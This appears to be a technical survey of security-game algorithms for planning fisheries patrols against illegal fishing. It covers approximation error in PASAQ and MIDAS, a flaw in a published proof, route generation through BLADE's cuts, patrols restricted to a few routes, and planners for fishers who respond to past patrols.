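The number of binary variables is the same for 10 types as for 80, because the x's and z's describe the single patrol that all types respond to. Each new type has its own slopes but adds only one constraint, ξ ≥ L(x, w). A program that treated each type separately would have needed 2,560 binary variables for 10 types and 20,480 for 80.

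### How large the error is

With few segments, the straight lines can be far from the curves. For the wary fisher, whose coverage weight w1 is −9.85, exp(w1·x) drops steeply from 1 at no coverage to 0.14 at coverage of 0.2, then flattens out. With five segments, the first straight line joins these two points. At coverage of 0.1, the line is at 0.57 while the true value is 0.37, so the program overestimates the ground's attractiveness by about half.

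The table shows the error at the midpoint of the first segment, and the number of binary variables for 64 grounds and for the 625 grounds in the COmPASS test.

| Segments | True value | Straight line | Error | Binary variables, 64 grounds | Binary variables, 625 grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 256 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 576 | 5,625 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1,216 | 11,875 |

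The error is larger for warier types. With a coverage weight of −30 and five segments, the line is at 0.50 at the midpoint of the first segment, while the curve is at 0.05. COmPASS keeps the most extreme types it fits, so a robust planner may well have to handle weights of this size.

Some of the error cancels because it affects both N and D. If every ground had the same coverage, both would be too large by similar proportions. But the remaining error can still change the patrol. In the two-ground example, the best patrol against the wary fisher is 0.56 on A and 0.24 on B, which loses 1.93. With five segments, the approximate program chooses 0.6 and 0.2 instead and loses 2, the same as the patrol for a perfectly rational fisher. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, the approximate utility is one straight line divided by another, so it either only rises or only falls. The program therefore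 picks a breakpoint in this example. Ten segments give the same answer, since 0.6 is still the best breakpoint. With 20, the program can choose 0.55 and 0.25, which loses 1.94. Of these three settings, only 20 segments gives the agency any benefit from modelling the fisher's behaviour.

The first segment is especially important for fisheries because patrol coverage is low. In the COmPASS test, average coverage was between 1.6 and 8 per cent, so with five segments most cells would lie in the first one, where the approximation is worst. At 8 per cent coverage, the true value of the wary fisher's exponential is 0.45, while the straight-line approximation is 0.66. PASAQ and MIDAS both use equal segments, but shorter segments near zero and longer ones elsewhere would reduce the error without adding binary variables.

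### What the proofs guarantee

Yang proves that approximating exp(−β·x) with K straight-line segments is never off by more than β/K. For a SUQR type, β is the size of the coverage weight, so the limit for the wary fisher is 1.97 with five segments and 0.49 with 20, both far above the actual errors.

From this, Yang and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse PASAQ's patrol can be than the true optimum:

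2·C₁/K + (C₂ + 1)·ε

Here ε is the gap at which the binary search stops, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the payoffs and on β. The formula shows that PASAQ can come as close to the best patrol as the user likes. But it is a poor guide to the error for any particular K, because C₁ contains the factor exp(β), which is about 19,000 for the wary fisher. With payoffs between −10 and 10, as in the MIDAS experiments, the first term is about 46 million for five segments, although no patrol could be worse than the best one by more than 20. According to De Nittis and Trovò, ARROW, a later method that limits regret, combines the same two steps and has an error of order ε + 1/M, where M is its number of segments.

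Brown and colleagues derive their own limit for MIDAS, but their proof contains a mistake. They need a Lipschitz constant for r·D − N, an upper limit on how fast it can change as coverage changes. In an intermediate step, they take the difference between exp(w1·x) at two levels of coverage to be at most exp(w1) times the difference in coverage. But the curve's slope at zero coverage is w1, not exp(w1). For the wary fisher, that slope is −9.85, while exp(−9.85) is about 0.00005. Raising coverage from 0 to 0.1 lowers the exponential by 0.63, but the proof allows a change of at most 0.000005.

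The step is correct only for coverage weights between about −0.57 and 1, and every weight that Nguyen and colleagues fitted in their laboratory games is far outside that range. The later steps do not correct the error. The final formula contains the payoffs but not the weights, and it can be much too small. For example, when r is 0 and a ground has payoffs of 10 and −10 for the fisher and 10 and −5 for the defender, the wary fisher's term in r·D − N has a slope of about 580 at zero coverage, but the formula allows a slope of only about 43.

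The main conclusion still holds because the slope is finite, so the approximation improves with more segments. Yang's proof for PASAQ uses the correct slope at zero, and the same argument would work for each type in MIDAS. But Brown and colleagues' formula is not a sound way to decide how many segments are enough. An agency using it would conclude that a very wary type is no harder to approximate than a bold one, when it is in fact harder.

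### Tests of PASAQ and MIDAS

The experiments are a better guide than the proofs to how many segments to use. In Yang and colleagues' games with one QR attacker, PASAQ with at least ten segments did almost as well as the exact GOSAQ. Both solved games with up to 1,000 targets in under five minutes when the defender could assign guards freely. When the defender could use only plans from a random list, GOSAQ slowed down exponentially as targets were added, while PASAQ needed less than four minutes for 200 targets and 12,000 plans.

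Brown and colleagues tested MIDAS on square grids from 5×5 to 8×8, with 30 random games for each size. The fisher's reward was between 1 and 10 in each cell and his penalty was −10. The defender gained 10 from a capture and lost between 1 and 10 from an undisturbed trip. The fisher types came from Coast Guard data. They used five segments and ten types except when varying these settings.

Going from 5 to 10 segments raised the defender's guaranteed utility considerably on every grid, and going from 10 to 20 raised it much less. This fits the error in approximating the exponential, which falls by 0.12 in the first step and 0.05 in the second. The average utilities in the paper's graph lie between about −0.4 and 0.8, so even a few tenths of a point mattered.

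Each patrol in these games visited half of the cells, a much larger share than in the Gulf, so far fewer cells would have had coverage low enough to fall in the steep first segment. An agency with thin coverage might therefore still gain noticeably from using more than ten segments.

On the three smaller grids, run times increased with the number of segments. On the 8×8 grid, MIDAS was faster with 10 or 20 segments than with five. All the averages were below about 4,000 seconds, or a little over an hour. Brown and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of rounds in which MIDAS had to check whether real routes could produce its proposed coverage and correct it if not. It averaged 125 rounds with five segments, 82 with 10 and 70 with 20. Each round took longer with more segments, but the better approximation led to more useful corrections, so MIDAS needed fewer rounds. Every round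 includes a binary search. If a search takes about ten guesses, 125 rounds require solving well over a thousand mixed-integer programs for a single patrol.

When Brown and colleagues varied the number of fisher types from 10 to 80, the average guaranteed utilities ranged from about −1.2 to 0.2. Utility generally fell as they added types, but in some cases it rose. With an exact solution, it could not rise if the larger set of types contained the smaller one.

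They suggest that five segments were too coarse. This is plausible if the graph shows the true worst case of the patrol that the program returns. That value can rise as types are added, because a coarse program may pick a poor patrol for 10 types and, by luck, a better one for 20. The best value of the approximate program cannot rise, since a new type only adds a constraint. If the graph shows the approximate values, there must be another explanation, for instance that the larger sets of types did not include the smaller ones.

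The number of types hardly affected run time on the small grids, but on the 8×8 grid run time rose sharply with more types, and the longest averages were several hours (the graph's scale ends at 14,000 seconds, just under four hours). This happened even though the program had 256 binary variables in every 8×8 run. Each type's constraint involves the coverage of all 64 cells, and with 80 such constraints it is harder for the software to rule out combinations of segments.

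An agency that plans once a quarter could easily wait a few hours for a run. But the Gulf grid that Haskell and colleagues used has nearly ten times as many cells as the largest one in these tests, and Brown and colleagues do not report how MIDAS performs at that size. PASAQ's results with 1,000 targets suggest that the number of cells alone need not make the computation impractical, but those results are for one type of attacker and a defender who can assign guards freely, and neither condition holds for MIDAS.

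## Handling the number of possible patrol routes

In most of the calculations so far, the defender could divide coverage among the grounds as she liked. But a boat sails a route that covers several grounds together, so some allocations of coverage are impossible even when they add up to the right total effort.

Suppose there are three equally rich grounds and one boat, which has time to visit either grounds 1 and 2 or grounds 2 and 3. If it visits grounds 1 and 2 with probability a, and grounds 2 and 3 otherwise, the three coverages are a, 1 and 1 − a. The total is always 2, but the boat can't divide it evenly, at 2/3 per ground, because both trips include ground 2.

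A planner who ignores this will overestimate the patrol's effect. Suppose the game is zero-sum, and the fisher gains 4 from an undisturbed trip and loses 2 if caught. With coverage of 2/3 everywhere, he would make nothing on average. But the best real patrol makes each of the two possible patrol trips half the time, so grounds 1 and 3 have coverage of only 1/2. A perfectly rational fisher would gain an average of 1 per trip there.

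One way to measure how far a plan is from being achievable is to add up the differences in coverage, ignoring their signs. The even split is 2/3 away from the nearest real patrol, with a difference of 1/3 at ground 2 and another 1/3 shared between grounds 1 and 3. The planner can rule it out with an extra constraint. Under any mixture of the two trips, the coverages of grounds 1 and 3 add up to 1, so every real patrol satisfies

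x1 + x3 ≤ 1

while the even split has x1 + x3 = 4/3. The technical name for such a constraint, which all achievable patrols satisfy and an unattainable plan violates, is a cut. With this cut and total coverage still at 2, the best plan is 1/2, 1 and 1/2, which the boat can carry out.

The same problem arises in scheduling air marshals. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with five flights and three marshals, each of whom can take any of five pairs of flights. No flight may have more than one marshal, so only two of the three can work at once, and every flight can have a coverage of at most 0.8. ERASER-C, the algorithm behind the IRIS scheduling system, is correct for simple round trips but gives a coverage of 1 here. With the example's payoffs, the defender would expect to gain 1 from an attack but would actually lose 0.2.

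In small games, a planner can avoid such errors by listing every possible plan and calculating only with mixtures of them. Larger games have too many plans to list. With 100 flights, three flights to a schedule and ten marshals, there are up to 100,000 schedules and about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to assign the marshals to them. Even a single boat can have too many routes to list. On an 8×8 grid, the largest in the MIDAS tests, a patrol covers 32 cells. If the boat moves to one of four neighbouring cells at each step, it has up to 4³¹ courses from a given start, or about 5 × 10¹⁸, before the planner excludes those that leave the grid or repeat a cell.

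By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most n + 1 of these routes can produce any achievable coverage of n cells. A patrol covering 64 cells therefore needs at most 65 routes, but finding the right ones is hard.

### Branch-and-price for rational attackers

Jain and colleagues' program, ASPEN, finds them by column generation. It starts with a few plans and computes the best mixture of them. The solution also gives each target a weight, which measures how much extra coverage there would help the defender. A second program then searches all possible plans for the one with the highest total weight. If that plan would improve the mixture, ASPEN adds it and solves again. Otherwise, no plan would improve the mixture, so it is optimal even though ASPEN has never listed most of the plans.

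ASPEN searches for a new plan quickly because it treats the search as a network flow problem. Each schedule is a path from a source to a sink, and marshals are the flow along these paths. An extra constraint limits the total flow through each flight to one marshal.

ASPEN also has to find which target the attacker will choose. A perfectly rational attacker picks a single target, so ASPEN goes through the targets one by one and finds the best patrol for the case where he chooses that target. A quick calculation that ignores most of the scheduling limits gives an upper bound on how good a patrol can be in each case, and ASPEN skips the cases that cannot beat the best patrol so far. Combining this branching search with column generation is called branch-and-price. In tests with 200 flights, ten marshals and 1,000 schedules of five flights each, ASPEN generated an average of 941 joint plans out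 of up to 2.6 × 10²³.

In some games with rational attackers, the planner can safely compute coverage first and find the routes afterwards. Bustamante, Bucarey and colleagues do this in *Playing Stackelberg Security Games in Perfect Formulations* (2024), using column generation to recover the mixed strategy in polynomial time. The approach requires constraints that describe achievable coverage exactly. In the three-ground example, the planner would need to know from the start that x1 + x3 ≤ 1 and x2 = 1. For boats with complicated routes, nobody can list all the constraints in advance.

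### Why branch-and-price fails for imperfect attackers

In *Scaling-Up Security Games with Boundedly Rational Adversaries* (2013), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried to extend branch-and-price to attackers who follow quantal response. Such an attacker may strike any target, so there is no short list of cases to branch on. Their program, COCOMO, instead approximates the exponential curves with straight lines and branches on the segment in which each target's coverage falls. It could not handle large games.

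Choosing one of K segments for each of n targets gives Kⁿ combinations. For 15 segments and 60 targets, that is about 4 × 10⁷⁰, compared with 60 cases for a rational attacker. COCOMO can rule out many combinations at once, but it has to run column generation again at every branch it examines.

Yang tested COCOMO on random games in which each marshal covered two flights. It could not solve games with 80 targets within 50 minutes. With 60 targets, it finished only when the tolerance (how far the result may fall below the optimum) was more than 0.05, on payoffs between −10 and 10. With an S-shaped response curve instead of the exponential and a tolerance of 0.02, it did not finish at any size tested, even 20 targets.

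### BLADE: solve, project, cut

The same team's second program, BLADE, avoids branching over routes. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve the planning problem using only the limits on coverage found so far. Real patrols face more limits than these, so none can do better than this solution.
2. Find the mixture of real plans whose coverage is closest to the solution, generating new plans as needed. This step is called projection.
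3. If the distance is zero, stop, because the solution is achievable and therefore optimal. Otherwise, add a cut that excludes it and go back to step 1.

The user can add their own requirements at the start. Yang's example is covering half of all flights to Chicago, and a fisheries agency might want a minimum coverage for a spawning ground. These requirements slowed COCOMO considerably but had little effect on BLADE's speed.

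Suppose BLADE begins the three-ground example with just the trip to grounds 1 and 2. Its coverage of 1, 1 and 0 is 4/3 away from the even split. The linear program that computes this distance also produces a constant, u, which is 2 here, and a weight between −1 and 1 for each ground. The weight is 1 for ground 3, which has too little coverage, and −1 for grounds 1 and 2, which have too much. A new trip can reduce the distance if the weights of the grounds it visits, plus u, total more than zero. For the trip to grounds 2 and 3, the total is −1 + 1 + 2 = 2, so BLADE adds that trip.

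The distance then falls to 2/3, the prices change to 1, −1 and 1, and u becomes 0. Neither trip now scores above zero, so the projection is complete. The final prices also supply the cut:

x1 − x2 + x3 ≤ 0

The even split violates this cut by 2/3, which is its distance from the nearest real patrol. The cut is slightly stronger than x1 + x3 ≤ 1, because x2 can be less than 1 in the planning problem. Both trips satisfy it with equality, so it touches the set of achievable patrols. Yang calls this a deep cut and proves that the projection always yields one.

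BLADE runs column generation once per round instead of once per branch. In games with 60 targets, it needed 29 rounds on average. Each round also tightens an upper and a lower bound on the defender's best result. The upper bound comes from the solution to the planning problem, and the lower bound comes from the best mixture of the plans generated so far. An agency short of time can stop when the bounds are close enough and use that mixture.

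### Using the gradient to improve cuts

Plain distance treats all grounds alike, even though coverage matters more at some than at others. In the three-ground example, every value of a from 1/3 to 2/3 is equally close to the even split. But a perfectly rational fisher earns 1 per trip when a is 1/2 and 2 per trip when a is 1/3 or 2/3, so the projection may well return a poor patrol.

A version called WBLADE weights the difference at each ground by the gradient, the rate at which the defender's result improves with extra coverage there. It adds a constant to keep all the weights positive. The nearest patrol is then more likely to be good, and the cut tends to remove plans that look attractive but cannot be achieved.

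The weighting is still only a rule of thumb. If extra coverage mattered even slightly more at ground 1 than at ground 3, the weighted projection would jump to a = 2/3 and leave ground 3 with coverage of only 1/3. The next rounds have to correct such mistakes.

On average, though, the weighting reduced the number of rounds for 60 targets from 29 to 23. Adding both kinds of cut in every round reduced it further, to 17, but this meant computing 34 cuts and took longer overall. WBLADE was the fastest of the three versions, and with the S-shaped response curve it solved games with 20 targets in less than seven seconds.

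### Carrying the method over to many fisher types

BLADE plans for one type of attacker, but Brown and colleagues needed only small changes to use its cuts in MIDAS, which plans for several. The set of achievable patrols depends only on the boats, so a cut that excludes an impossible patrol is valid for every type of fisher. The fisher types affect only step 1, which MIDAS solves with the binary search and straight-line approximations described earlier.

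The gradient needs more care with several types, because the worst-case result has a kink wherever one type replaces another as the worst. Brown and colleagues propose using the gradient for the type that is currently worst, or a mixture of gradients if several are tied. They do not report whether their experiments used this weighting or plain distance.

### Finding routes in a graph of places and times

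MIDAS generates new routes with a graph that has one node for every ground at every time step. A link from ground 7 at step 3 to ground 8 at step 4 means the boat can make that move. One unit of flow from source to sink traces a complete route, and MIDAS looks for the route with the highest total price.

The graph is much smaller than the number of routes it contains. For a 32-step patrol of an 8×8 grid with moves between neighbouring cells, it has 2,048 nodes and 6,944 links. It can represent many practical limits. For example, the patrols in the experiments had to start and end in the first row of the grid, so the source and the sink need links only to that row. Leaving out a link forbids a move that is too far for one time step.

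The experiments also limited each patrol to one visit per ground, but the graph alone does not enforce this. Ground 7 at step 3 and ground 7 at step 5 are different nodes, so a route can pass through both and count the ground's price twice. Suppose a patrol has four steps and can visit neighbouring grounds with prices of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The search would return a route that sails back and forth between the first two, because it scores 3.4 in the graph, even though those two grounds are worth only 1.7 together and visiting all four is worth 1.9.

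A constraint on the total flow through all copies of a ground, like the one in ASPEN, would enforce the rule. But the best flow may then send half a boat along each of two routes. Preventing this requires whole-number variables, which can make the problem much harder to solve. On an arbitrary map, even deciding whether any route visits every ground exactly once is NP-complete.

Brown and colleagues write only that the flow must satisfy "network flow constraints" and describe the search as a linear program that is easy to solve for any network. They don't explain how they enforced the visit-once rule. It is also unclear which moves between cells they allowed and how the method handles several boats, since the source in their graph supplies a single unit of flow. Anyone rebuilding MIDAS for a real fleet would have to settle all three points, and the published run times may not apply to the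 resulting version.

In *Layered Graph Security Games* (2024), the attacker chooses a route too. Both players pick a path through a graph arranged in layers, and the payoffs depend on how close the two paths come to each other. This might suit the Gulf better than a model in which the fisher simply appears at a fishing ground, because a lancha has to cross open water in both directions and the Coast Guard can intercept it on the way.

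### What it costs to ignore the routes

Brown and colleagues compared the full program (Robust), which runs MIDAS to completion, with two shortcuts, using 10, 20, 40 and 80 fisher types. The first shortcut, Average, is the patrol against a single averaged fisher, described earlier. The second, Marginal, runs MIDAS for a single round. It computes robust coverage without regard to routes, then uses one projection to turn the result into a mixture of real patrols. Marginal stands in for the approach that Haskell and colleagues took in COmPASS. The three methods ranked in the same order for every number of types.

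| Method | Fisher types | Route limits | Worst-case utility | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | One averaged type | Included throughout | Lowest | Shorter than Robust |
| Marginal | All | Ignored, then repaired once | Middle | Shortest, nearly constant |
| Robust | All | Included throughout | Highest | Longest, especially with 80 types |

Robust was almost bound to come first, because it maximises the quantity that the test measures. Average takes full account of the routes but ignores the differences between fishers, and Marginal does the reverse. Marginal did better than Average, so in these games ignoring the differences between fishers hurt the worst-case result more than ignoring the routes did. Average might have done much better if the score had been averaged over all fishers.

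This comparison probably used one of the smaller grids, because all its run times were below about 70 seconds, whereas other MIDAS runs on the 8×8 grid took thousands. It therefore gives little idea of how much Marginal would lose on 625 cells, where real routes may restrict coverage more or less than they do on a small square grid. Marginal's speed would mainly matter where the full program cannot finish.

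### Mixtures with few routes

The best mixture may contain dozens of routes, and boat crews have to learn them. According to *The price of usability* (Mc Carthy, Laan and colleagues, 2018), the US Coast Guard limited the number of plans in its randomised patrols of the Staten Island Ferry to avoid overloading boat operators. The paper defines the price of usability as the defender's utility with the best unrestricted mixture divided by her utility with the best mixture of at most k plans. Finding the best restricted mixture is NP-hard, even when the unrestricted game is easy to solve.

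Their simplest method picks k plans, allowing repeats, and uses each with probability 1/k. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that some mixture of this kind comes within ε of the optimum if

k > 4·log(1 + n) / ε²

where n is the number of choices open to the attacker. For 625 grounds and ε = 0.1, this requires about 2,600 routes, which is no help to a boat crew. The results in practice were much better. In simulated airport screening, the price of usability fell almost to 1 (no loss) as k rose to 10. Choosing the plans well mattered a great deal. Solving the full problem and keeping only the top k plans gave a price about 30 per cent higher on average, and in the worst case it roughly doubled.

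A ratio is a poor measure when utilities are close to zero, as they were in the MIDAS games. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 would give a ratio of 2, even though it is small compared with the range of payoffs in those games, −10 to 10. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2024) uses a more informative scale, on which 0 per cent is the result with one fixed route and 100 per cent is the result with an unrestricted mixture.

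In a simulation, a professor chased a student through a real campus path network and succeeded if their paths shared a segment. Three routes gave more than 90 per cent of the benefit of randomising when paths had five to seven steps, and about 80 per cent when they had eight. The probabilities assigned to the routes also mattered. In one set of games, three routes with freely chosen probabilities gave over 95 per cent of the benefit, while the equal-probability method with k = 3 gave less than 80 per cent.

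These results may not carry over to open sea. Many paths on a campus share junctions, so a few patrol routes can cover most of them, but a fishing ground in the middle of the Gulf has no such junctions around it. Suppose a boat can visit only one of four equally rich grounds on each trip, with the same payoffs of 4 and −2. With three routes, one ground is always unpatrolled, and a perfectly rational fisher makes 4 there, just as he would against a single fixed route. His payoff falls to 2.5 only when a fourth route brings coverage to 1/4 everywhere.

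At the lowest level of effort in the COmPASS test, total coverage equalled full coverage of ten of the 625 cells. Three such plans would reach at most 30 cells and leave at least 595 permanently unguarded. Boundedly rational crews would take time to find the gaps and would not all move there, so the loss would be smaller than against a perfectly rational fisher. Neither team tested boundedly rational fishers.

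An agency also cannot rely on extending a short list of routes to get the best longer one. Afiouni and colleagues prove that the best mixture of three routes may have no route in common with the best mixture of four, and they saw similar behaviour in a simulation of where to place air defences. They find the best mixture directly, by adding a yes-or-no variable for whether each route is used and allowing at most k routes. The computation was slowest for k between 5 and 10 in the campus game, and for larger games they report only the cases that finished within 12 hours.

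The same method can limit the starting points instead of the routes. In the campus game, using four of the professor's eight possible starting points gave almost the full benefit, with no limit on the number of routes from each. A coast guard could use the method to choose which harbours to sail from, while still varying the rest of each patrol.

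## Planning when fishers learn of patrol changes late

COmPASS and MIDAS both assume that crews know the current coverage of every ground. When COmPASS changes the patrol at the start of a quarter, the crews in its model respond on the first day. Real crews would need time to notice the change. Until then they would keep avoiding the grounds patrolled last quarter, and an agency that expects this can send its boats where the crews are about to go.

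### The green security game

In the green security game, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2015, fishers respond to a weighted average of the current patrol and earlier ones. If x(t) is the coverage of a ground in round t, a fisher believes that it is

x′(t) = α0·x(t) + α1·x(t − 1) + … + αΓ·x(t − Γ)

The weights α are never negative and add up to 1. The fisher's memory length, Γ, is the number of past rounds that affect the fisher's response. If α0 = 1, fishers fully observe the current patrol, as in COmPASS. If α0 = 0 and Γ = 1, they respond only to the previous round's patrol.

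Fishers choose grounds by SUQR, using the coverage they believe in. But the chance that a patrol catches them depends on the actual coverage. The defender's result in round t is therefore

E(t) = Σ qᵢ(w, x′(t))·Uᵈᵢ(x(t))

where the sum runs over all fishers and all grounds i. She wants the highest average of E(t) over T rounds. This is harder than planning each round separately, because a patrol affects both the catches in its own round and where fishers go in later ones.

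Fang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a ranger who guards one of two equally important areas each day. All last year she chose between them at random, so she caught half of the snares. The poachers are perfectly rational, but they reconsider only every two weeks, based on the patrol they saw most recently. In early January they still have no preference, so half of their snares are in the first area. If the ranger guards only that area for two weeks, she catches half. The poachers then move all their snares to the second area, and she moves there too and catches them all, which brings her average for the month to 75 per cent. Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015), in *Defender Strategies In Domains Involving Frequent Adversary Interaction*, use the same example with a fisheries patroller and illegal nets.

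If the ranger kept switching areas every two weeks and the poachers kept responding to the previous two weeks' patrols, she would catch every snare from mid-January on. That is unrealistic, and Fang and colleagues add that the poachers should be expected to adapt further. A poacher who works out the pattern puts his snares in the unguarded area and loses none. Once half of the poachers do this, the ranger again catches 50 per cent of the snares, and if more do, she would do better to choose an area at random.

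The gain can be just as large in the two-ground fishing example, where the best constant patrol, 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, loses 2 a trip against a perfectly rational fisher. Suppose the agency instead puts all 0.8 of its coverage on A in one round and on B in the next. If the fisher responds only to the previous round, he always goes to the ground where the boat now is. The agency breaks even in the A rounds and gains 1 a trip in the B rounds, for an average gain of 0.5 a trip.

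Fishers who care little about patrols are harder to steer by moving the boat. Against the bold fisher, whose weights are (−2, 0.37, 0.15), the defender loses about 2.08 per trip with the same alternation but only 1.31 by keeping all the coverage on A. This fisher makes more than half of his trips to A even when he believes the boat is there, so the defender cannot count on finding him at B.

### PlanAhead: looking a few rounds ahead

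With ten grounds and 100 rounds, optimising all the rounds together means choosing 1,000 coverages at once in a problem with many local peaks. Fang and colleagues' first planner, PlanAhead-M, instead optimises only the current round and the next M − 1, as if the game ended there. The patrol agency carries out the first patrol of this plan, then plans again in the next round.

With M = 1, the planner is myopic and ignores future rounds. If fishers respond only to the previous round, their choices in the current round are already settled, so the defender's result is linear in current coverage. The planner therefore assigns each guard full time to one of the grounds where extra coverage would help most. This patrol doesn't vary within the round, and it relies entirely on fishers being slow to notice.

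Planning two rounds ahead usually helps, but it can produce very poor results. In Fang and colleagues' example, one guard protects two areas, and a single poacher always goes to the area left unguarded in the previous round. The guard has just been in the first area. The payoffs below are the defender's, and 100 represents any large number.

| Where the poacher goes | Guard is there | Guard is elsewhere |
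| --- | --- | --- |
| First area | 2 | 1 |
| Second area | 100 | 3 |

The poacher is about to enter the second area. If the guard goes there now, she earns 100, and the most she can earn in the next round is 2. If she waits in the first area, she earns 3 now and can collect the 100 in the next round. Waiting gives 103 instead of 102, so PlanAhead-2 waits. The same choice recurs every round, so it keeps waiting and collects the 100 only in the final round. It averages about 4 per round over 100 rounds, while alternating between the areas averages 51. The myopic planner would have alternated from the start, so planning further ahead can earn less.

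To remedy this, Fang and colleagues multiply the result of each later round in the plan by a further factor of γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.75, waiting is worth 3 + 75 = 78, and acting now is worth 100 + 1.5 = 101.5. In this example, any discount below about 0.99 is enough. (As printed, the paper's condition applies the discount only near the end of the game, where it could not have this effect. The inequality is probably the wrong way round.)

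### FixedSequence: repeating a short cycle

The second planner, FixedSequence-M, looks for the best cycle of M patrols, which the agency repeats until the game ends. It solves one optimisation problem for the whole game instead of one per round. Fang and colleagues also expect cycles to be easier to carry out, because guards only have to alternate between a few kinds of patrol. FixedSequence-1 repeats the same patrol in every round, so fishers' beliefs are always correct, and it gives the same patrol as planning under full observation.

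For fishers who respond only to the previous round, some cycle of length M achieves at least this fraction of the best possible result:

(1 − 1/M)·(Z − 1)/(Z + 1), where Z = ⌈T/M⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With T = 100 and M = 2, Z is 50 and the fraction is ½ × 49/51, or about 0.48.

*Towards Addressing Spatio-Temporal Aspects in Security Games* (Fang, 2016) gives the full proof. It starts with the sequence of M patrols that has the best average over its last M − 1 rounds, so no stretch of M − 1 rounds in the optimal plan can have a better average. Repeating this sequence can lower the result only in the first round of each cycle, when fishers still hold beliefs from the end of the previous cycle. This gives the factor 1 − 1/M. The other factor accounts for the first round of the game and an unfinished cycle at the end.

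For a longer memory, the first factor becomes 1 − Γ/M, and the cycle must be longer than the memory. The table gives the guarantee for 100 rounds.

| Cycle length M | Memory of one round | Memory of two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.48 | None |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Very long cycles have a weaker guarantee because few of them fit into the game. In a game of twelve monthly rounds, the guarantee never exceeds 0.40, even with a memory of one round.

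These fractions are weaker than they sound because they apply to payoffs rescaled so that the worst possible result is zero. In the two-ground example, the worst result is a loss of 8 a trip and the best plan gains 0.5, a range of 8.5. A guarantee of 0.48 covers only about 4.1 of that range, which allows a loss of 3.9 a trip, while the constant patrol loses only 2. A more useful guarantee is that the best cycle is never worse than the best constant patrol, since repeating one patrol M times is also a cycle. Both guarantees hold only if the solver finds the best cycle. Fang's solver finds only approximate solutions, though many random restarts make a good one more likely.

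### The simulated games

Fang and colleagues tested the planners on two sets of 32 random games, each lasting 100 rounds of 30 days. The smaller games had five attackers, three targets and one guard. The larger games, with 100 attackers and ten targets, were the ones used to test Bayesian updating. The defender began with a maximin patrol and knew every attacker's SUQR weights and memory.

When attackers responded only to the previous round, both planners significantly outperformed the constant and myopic patrols in both sets. The paper shows these gains only in bar charts, without numbers. Discounting sometimes improved PlanAhead. FixedSequence was much faster overall in the smaller games. In the larger games, each algorithm had a one-hour limit.

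The advantage of planning depended on α0, the weight attackers gave to the current patrol. In the larger games with a memory of one round, two-round versions of both planners did significantly better than the constant and myopic patrols when α0 was below 0.5. At α0 = 1, all four did about equally well.

The case of two alternating patrols suggests why 0.5 matters. Suppose fishers give equal weight to the current round and the last one. They then always expect the average of the two patrols, so their choices never change. Because the defender's result is linear in actual coverage, alternating gives the same average result as using the average patrol every round. If fishers give the current round a weight below 0.5, they lean towards grounds that have just gained coverage, which is what the agency wants, whereas a weight above 0.5 makes them lean away from those grounds.

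The next table shows the results of full alternation between A and B against the wary fisher, whose weights are (−9.85, 0.37, 0.15). The best constant patrol against him loses 1.93 a trip at every value of α0.

| Weight on the current round, α0 | Defender's average result per trip |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −3.59 |
| 1 | −5.50 |

Full alternation stops being worthwhile once α0 reaches about 0.39. An agency that knew α0 would adjust the size of the swing, but one that wrongly assumed it was zero could lose far more than it had hoped to gain. In the simulated games, small errors in the defender's estimate did much less damage, and FixedSequence-2 still did significantly better than the constant patrol when the true α0 was below 0.5.

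An agency can influence α0 by choosing how long its rounds are. If crews take two weeks to notice a change, they spend about half of a month-long round responding to the old patrol, but all of a two-week round. The model simplifies this by keeping α0 the same throughout a round.

### Misjudging how long fishers remember

Fang and colleagues also set PlanAhead to plan for attackers with a memory of three rounds when the true length was between one and four. When the true memory was one or two rounds, PlanAhead still did significantly better than the constant and myopic patrols. When it was four, attackers could exploit the defender's plan because they remembered more than she had allowed for. Fang and colleagues conclude that overestimating memory is safer than underestimating it, though they tested underestimation only by a single round.

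Cycles in the two-ground example show the same pattern. In the table, the fisher is perfectly rational, and each A or B marks the ground that gets all 0.8 of the coverage in that round. The three middle columns assume he gives equal weight to each round he remembers and none to the current one. The last column assumes he knows the current patrol. All figures are the defender's average result per trip.

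| Cycle | Remembers 1 round | Remembers 2 | Remembers 3 | Knows the current patrol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | +0.50 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −5.50 |
| A, A, B | −0.67 | +0.33 | −2.67 | −4.67 |
| A, A, A, B | −1.25 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −4.25 |
| Constant, 0.6 and 0.2 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

Each cycle does best against the memory length it suits. The defender still does better than with the constant patrol if the fisher remembers fewer rounds, but the two shorter cycles do worse than the constant patrol if he remembers more. The cycle A, A, A, B is safer because it has the same average coverage as the constant patrol, 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B. A fisher who remembers all four rounds finds the two grounds equally attractive, and the defender loses 2 a trip whichever he picks.

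The green security game allows fishers to have different SUQR weights but assumes they all have the same memory, which is a strong assumption for the Gulf. A captain with 28 arrests has probably learned more about patrols than a crew on its first trip. A mixed population makes the longer cycle more attractive. If a third of the fishers remember one round, a third two and a third three, the cycle A, B loses 2.5 a trip on average, A, A, B loses 1, and A, A, A, B loses 0.5.

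### Estimating memory from patrol records

Fang and colleagues assume that the defender knows Γ and the α weights, and leave learning them from attack data to future work. In principle, an analyst could estimate the weights in the same way as those of SUQR. Believed coverage adds w1·x′(t) to a ground's score, which is the same as

w1·α0·x(t) + w1·α1·x(t − 1) + … + w1·αΓ·x(t − Γ)

The analyst can therefore treat coverage in each recent round as a separate feature and fit a weight to each. The fitted weights add up to w1, and dividing each by w1 gives the corresponding α. This works only if the patrol has changed between rounds, because otherwise the features are identical. It would also need many more records than the COmPASS test had, which was about 30 incursions per quarter.

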